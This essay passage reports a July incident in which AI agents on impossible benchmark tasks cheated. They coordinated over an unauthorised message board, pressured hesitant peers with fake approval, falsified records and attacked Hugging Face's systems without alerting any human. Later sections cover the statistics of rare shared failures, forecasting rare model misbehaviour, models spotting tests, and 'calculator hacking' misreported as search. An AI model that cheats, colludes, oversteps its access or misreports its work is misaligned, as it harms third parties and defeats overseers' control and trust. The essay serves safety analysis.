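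The essay also estimates how alike the agents were from how fast they joined. In its simulation, participation rises from 20 to 90 percent in about 20 minutes when agents have identical thresholds, and in about 13 hours when their thresholds vary widely. The real rise took ten hours, which suggests that the agents varied a good deal. This is weak evidence, because the simulation's timescale depends on how long a single agent took to copy another's habit, and only two points on the real curve have been published. The board also didn't show how many agents were participating, and they may have joined when the attack began to look useful. Identical agents would also have joined over several hours if they read the news at different times.

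OpenAI did not notice any of this while it was happening. Its security alert came on July 19, eight days after the attack began. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests, but would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been. Monitoring for contact between agents would have given more warning than counting the agents taking part in the attack, since the main message board opened more than two days before participation began to climb.

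### What the agents had in common

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to find the board and use it.

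They also shared a mistaken belief. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that an automated scorer would check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include one, so they gained nothing from the attack. Agents on the board also passed the mistake on to newcomers.

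OpenAI's technical report describes the main model as an internal research model trained to keep working and to collaborate with other agents. During training, some agents found unauthorized ways to communicate, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI believes this behavior grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to work together.

Messages from other agents then persuaded some hesitant agents to continue. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company's systems. Another agent posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if someone with authority had approved. Agents also pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin the tasks of those who ran them, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others.

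A few agents organized much of the work. The busiest coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The Hugging Face attack had its own coordinators, and this agent was not one of its main organizers. The 11 most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once for reasons the investigators could not determine. The attack then faded, but because so many agents stopped together, nobody can tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

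OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. But OpenAI's agents had set up message boards during training in May, and Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes another board that began that month. An event that is rare for one agent may be likely in a large group. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a channel to the others, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of 20,000 will do so.

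The agents in this test also ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. That reduction may nearly eliminate joint failures if they require several agents to start misbehaving at once. But if one agent is enough to draw in the others, running 100 times as many agents would cancel out the improvement.

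### Reasons for joining, and refusals

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons for joining that each gave in its written reasoning. An agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

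The labels suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with a problem they all had. But that doesn't make their decisions independent, since many had learned from the board that the attack was possible. One agent cited both the problem and its peers' participation: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents also worked for the group to their own disadvantage. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Eric Wallace as saying that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that agents first wrote about "other agents" and later about a collective, but its examples come from excerpts OpenAI chose for a conference talk.

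Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out, and another that limited what it did but kept using stolen access. OpenAI quotes two more that declined. One agent could also restrain another. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. The objecting agent's scruples seem to have been narrow, since it appears to be the same agent whose discovery set off the main attack.

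Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered doing so, but some decided that reporting was not their job and others saw no easy way to do it.

### Shared weights or contact?

The investigators analyzed only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare otherwise similar agents with and without contact. Most of the isolated agents had the same weights as the attackers and did not join, which suggests that contact made the difference. But the agents that found the board also differed from the rest in other ways, including their tasks and how long they could work.

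The weights probably also helped cause the contact, since training had made this model more inclined to seek out other agents. They may also have made contact more effective. Agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while working on a similar task. To separate the effects of the weights from those of contact, researchers would have to give the same tasks to copies of one model and to a mix of unrelated models, and run each group with and without contact.

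The attack involved more than one model: about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of the internal research model, and about 5 percent, or 35 agents, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these figures are about right, roughly 60 percent of the research model's copies that had used the board joined the attack, compared with 30 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

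So contact can lead a model with different weights to join in, though perhaps less easily. The comparison is rough, because the 5 percent is a rounded estimate and the two groups may have had different tasks or amounts of time. Both models also come from OpenAI and may share much of their training. It is unknown how models from unrelated companies would have behaved on the same board.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They estimate that they had records of over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, but agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 percent of the records. OpenAI could also remove confidential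 details from the published report. These weaknesses make the accounts of why agents joined less certain, but they cast little doubt on the rough totals.

### Why anesthetic failures do not spread this way

Anesthetic failures can share a cause, but one patient's reaction does not cause another's. Even in Durango, the people who developed meningitis did not endanger the others who had been exposed. Only people who had received the contaminated drug were at risk, and officials could in principle list them all. In the July attack, each agent that joined could post something that made joining easier or more attractive for the next, so knowing which agents had started the attack would have been little help in predicting how many would end up in it.

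Contact between anesthesiologists has tended to limit harm, for example by letting them warn one another about rapacuronium. The agents also warned one another, but mostly about things that might interfere with their cheating.

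## What testing can show about rare shared failures

Events like the July attack are so rare that a developer usually has to estimate their frequency from a record that contains none. Such a record can be strong evidence about scattered failures but very weak evidence about shared ones.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model handles n independent uses, each with the same chance p of failing. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 percent if p is 3/n, and smaller if p is higher. So a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

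In the running example, three years without a failure amount to 30 million failure-free uses, which put the rate of independent failures below 1 in 10 million. The developer needs only 300,000 failure-free uses, or about 11 days, to support a rate of 1 in 100,000.

When testing for shared events, each year counts as one trial. Three years without a shared event put their frequency below about one a year, no matter how many times the model was used. The table applies this limit to a model like the one described earlier, which fails only in shared events that each make 100,000 uses fail.

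| True frequency of the event | Chance of three years without one | Average failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 5 percent | 1 in 100 |
| Once in 10 years | 74 percent | 1 in 1,000 |
| Once in 100 years | 97 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99.7 percent | 1 in 100,000 |

Only the rate in the last row meets a standard of 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating it this way would take 3,000 years without a shared failure. A model that fails a hundred times as often as the standard allows still has about a three in four chance of a clean record. Adding customers doesn't help, because it adds uses without adding years, and it may cause each failure to affect more people.

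Developers can do better with a trigger they know about. If a citywide power cut happens once in five years, and a company simulates 1,000 different power cuts without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the chance of failure in a power cut below 0.3 percent, or less than one such failure per city in about 1,700 years. This figure depends on how realistic the simulation is, and it doesn't cover triggers the company failed to think of.

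No mass event is visible in 18 years of Australian death totals, but by the rule of three, this only limits the rate of such events to less than about one every six years. A single vial or anesthetist can reach only a limited number of patients, which is better evidence that mass events are rare.

A use also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If reviewers check 1 percent of the 30 million uses and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. If they would catch only half of the failures in the uses they check, the limit is 1 in 50,000.

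### When tests share conditions

Many tests fall between fully independent uses and a single shared event. For these, statisticians calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here r is the average correlation between two trials, and the bracket is the one from the variance formula. Suppose testers run a model 30 times on each of 1,000 medical notes, and runs on the same note have a correlation of 0.80, the figure Chen found for repeated runs. The 30,000 runs then provide about as much information as 1,240 independent ones. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 400, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would be if all the runs were independent. The 1 in 400 figure is approximate because the formula matches the variance of the result, not the exact chance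 of seeing no failures.

However large n becomes, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. With r at 0.001, even 30 million uses count for only about 1,000.

This correction applies when uses share conditions, such as the same template, week or surrounding software. Shared weights alone don't require it. If testers draw every input independently from the mix the model will receive in use, each run is an independent trial of one fixed failure rate, no matter how many copies they run. Identical weights also make testing easier, because a result from one copy holds for all of them, whereas testing one anesthetist reveals little about another.

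The formula also doesn't apply when correlation comes only from doubt about the true rate. For the developer who earlier hesitated between 1 and 91 failures per million, r was about 0.00007. With that r, the formula would cap any test at about 14,000 effective uses, but 100,000 independent uses without a failure would nearly rule out the higher rate.

Wrongly assuming that test results are independent can make a run of passed tests look like far better evidence of reliability than it is. Salako and Zhao (2022) found this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability*, which examined a nuclear plant's safety system that had passed all its tests. If the results are correlated, software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test.

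*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that assuming tests are independent hardly matters in some cases but has too large an effect to ignore in others. Sometimes a system that never failed deserves less confidence than one that failed occasionally. A likely reason is that a few scattered failures are evidence that the tests covered varied conditions, while a perfect record could also come from tests that covered only easy ones.

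### Two warnings from 1993

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades ago, when regulators began to ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Two papers published in 1993 explained why testing could not show that software met such a target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A single machine on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand machines tested in parallel would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

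Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a fast flight-control system, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

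A backup doesn't solve the problem either, because it is just as hard to test whether two programs fail independently at such low rates. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run both for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that, for someone with no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running at least as long again. By that reasoning, a developer that has gone three years without a shared failure has an even chance of going three more, but only about a 3 percent chance of going another hundred.

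Developers have other evidence, such as their record with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it adds little. If a company's ten previous models all met a strict standard, and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failures can show that it didn't. Updating an AI model creates the same problem. If a developer replaces its model every six months, three years without a shared event are split among six models. The newest has been in use for at most six months, which is only long enough to rule out rates above about six shared events a year.

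Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell System's telephone switches as a success for complex software. The switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990. A one-hour outage equals the total downtime that target allows over 20 years.

Part of the 1993 argument is weaker for AI. Butler and Finelli assumed that few companies could afford to test more than ten machines, but an AI company can run thousands of copies faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the system that marks the answers can be trusted. An AI developer can easily produce 300,000 medical summaries, but checking that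 they are all correct is much harder.

According to the 2011 paper, there is also no single numerical limit for all software. The reliability a developer can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had suggested designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

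### A blood-pressure alarm and its test data

A large test can mislead if its examples differ from real use. Anesthetists have argued about whether this applies to the Hypotension Prediction Index, an algorithm from Edwards Lifesciences. It analyzes the pressure wave in a patient's artery and warns that blood pressure may soon fall too low. Its developers defined low pressure as an average below 65 millimeters of mercury for at least a minute. They took their examples of patients who were not in danger from periods when the pressure stayed above 75.

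Enevoldsen and Vistisen objected in *Anesthesiology* in 2022 that this selection left out patients who hover around 70 without getting worse. As a result, patients in the data with a reading between 65 and 75 nearly always got worse. An algorithm could score well by treating every such reading as a warning, and the validation could not expose this mistake because the developers had selected its data in the same way. Testing on ten times as many patients chosen by the same rule would have made the accuracy estimate more precise but would not have corrected the error.

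In 2024, a group that included company employees replied with a new analysis that followed patients forward from each reading instead of working backward from known episodes. The group found the index about as accurate as before. Whichever side is right about the size of the bias, it would be in every monitor that runs the algorithm. The false alarms it caused would still mostly be scattered, since each depends on one patient's blood pressure.

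### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Every prompt has some chance q of drawing a harmful answer. Testers can estimate q even when it is tiny, by running the prompt many times or by using the probabilities the model gives to particular words. They then look at the prompts with the highest q.

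The highest q tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues convert each q to a score, −log(−log q), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. They then extend the line to forecast the highest q for a larger number of prompts.

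They tested this mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 prompts, they forecast the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 percent, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test. A developer going from 1,000 prompts to the running example's 10 million uses would have to extend the line ten times further.

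The forecast gives one useful figure for shared failures, because it estimates how badly the model handles its worst input. If that input has a q of 1 in 60 and a software vendor sends it to 50,000 clinics, about 830 summaries will be wrong. The forecast can't tell anyone how likely the vendor is to send it. It also leaves out other kinds of trigger:

- inputs of a kind that the test prompts don't include
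- attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers
- failures that need many copies at once, such as the backlog during the San Francisco power cut or the messages between OpenAI's agents

Jones and colleagues acknowledge the first two gaps. The third follows from scoring one prompt at a time.

Later work suggests that the first gap is serious. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots. For all eleven models they tested, the method underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

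Schwarzer and Niekum also built a test in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's behavior on common prompts reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones will work. They therefore retrained the model so that its worst cases followed the line that the forecasts assume. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in the password test. However, they used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may improve its score without becoming safer.

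Forecasts are more accurate when the test prompts resemble those in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 questions in 25 wordings each and put 30 percent of the resulting prompts in the test. The results closely predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70 percent. Predicting the risk from a new kind of question after release would be harder.

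Another approach breaks a rare event into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, some of which work this way. If 1 prompt in 10 leads to a long answer, 1 in 10 long answers becomes very long, and 1 in 10 very long answers becomes nearly endless, then a nearly endless answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Testers can test one step at a time instead of waiting for the whole sequence to occur.

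Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used such steps to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 test runs. But they generated their prompts from random numbers, and caution that the results are meant for comparing models, not for predicting rates in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

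To make its tests more like real use, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations before releasing a model, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit is just low enough to check a standard of 1 in 100,000, but the method would miss a failure as rare as an anesthesia-attributable death in Australia.

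In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers can probably reduce. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were clearly better for behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

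Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly all the material in some traditional evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, all its copies will pass the test and may then fail together in use. Replays reduce this problem, but a trigger that has never occurred will be missing from them too.

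### Measured AI failure rates beside anesthesia's

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the best model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and the worst in 62.8 percent.

| Event | Rate |
|---|---|
| Anesthesia-related death, Australia | 1 in 64,000 anesthetics |
| Cardiac arrest around surgery, United Kingdom | 1 in 3,000 anesthetics |
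| Potentially serious complication, United Kingdom | 1 in 18 anesthetics |
| Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | 1 in 2,800 answers |
| Cheating by the best model in Gray Swan's tests | 1 in 125 runs |
| Cheating by the worst model in Gray Swan's tests | about 5 in 8 runs |

Calculator hacking is about as common as cardiac arrest around surgery, but comparing their rates means little without accounting for severity. A death occurs after efforts to prevent it have failed, whereas cheating happens along the way and usually harms nobody in a test. Cheating is more like a complication, which anesthesia teams usually catch in time. If 1 case of cheating in 1,000 led to serious harm, the best model's rate of serious harm would be 1 in 125,000 runs and the worst model's about 1 in 1,600. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it surely depends on whether the agent is tidying a spreadsheet or running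 a hospital's computers. Ordinary tasks may also offer fewer chances to cheat than the test scenarios do.

Measured rates can also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

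Aviation and anesthesia both have an outcome that is easy to count. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, puts the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation at about 1 in 16 million flights and says the death rate per kilometer took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. It also says that AI has no single outcome like a safe landing to track.

An average over scenarios also doesn't show how likely copies are to fail together. The best model's 0.8 percent could come from cheating in 0.8 percent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, if many copies met that scenario on the same day, a fifth of them would cheat.
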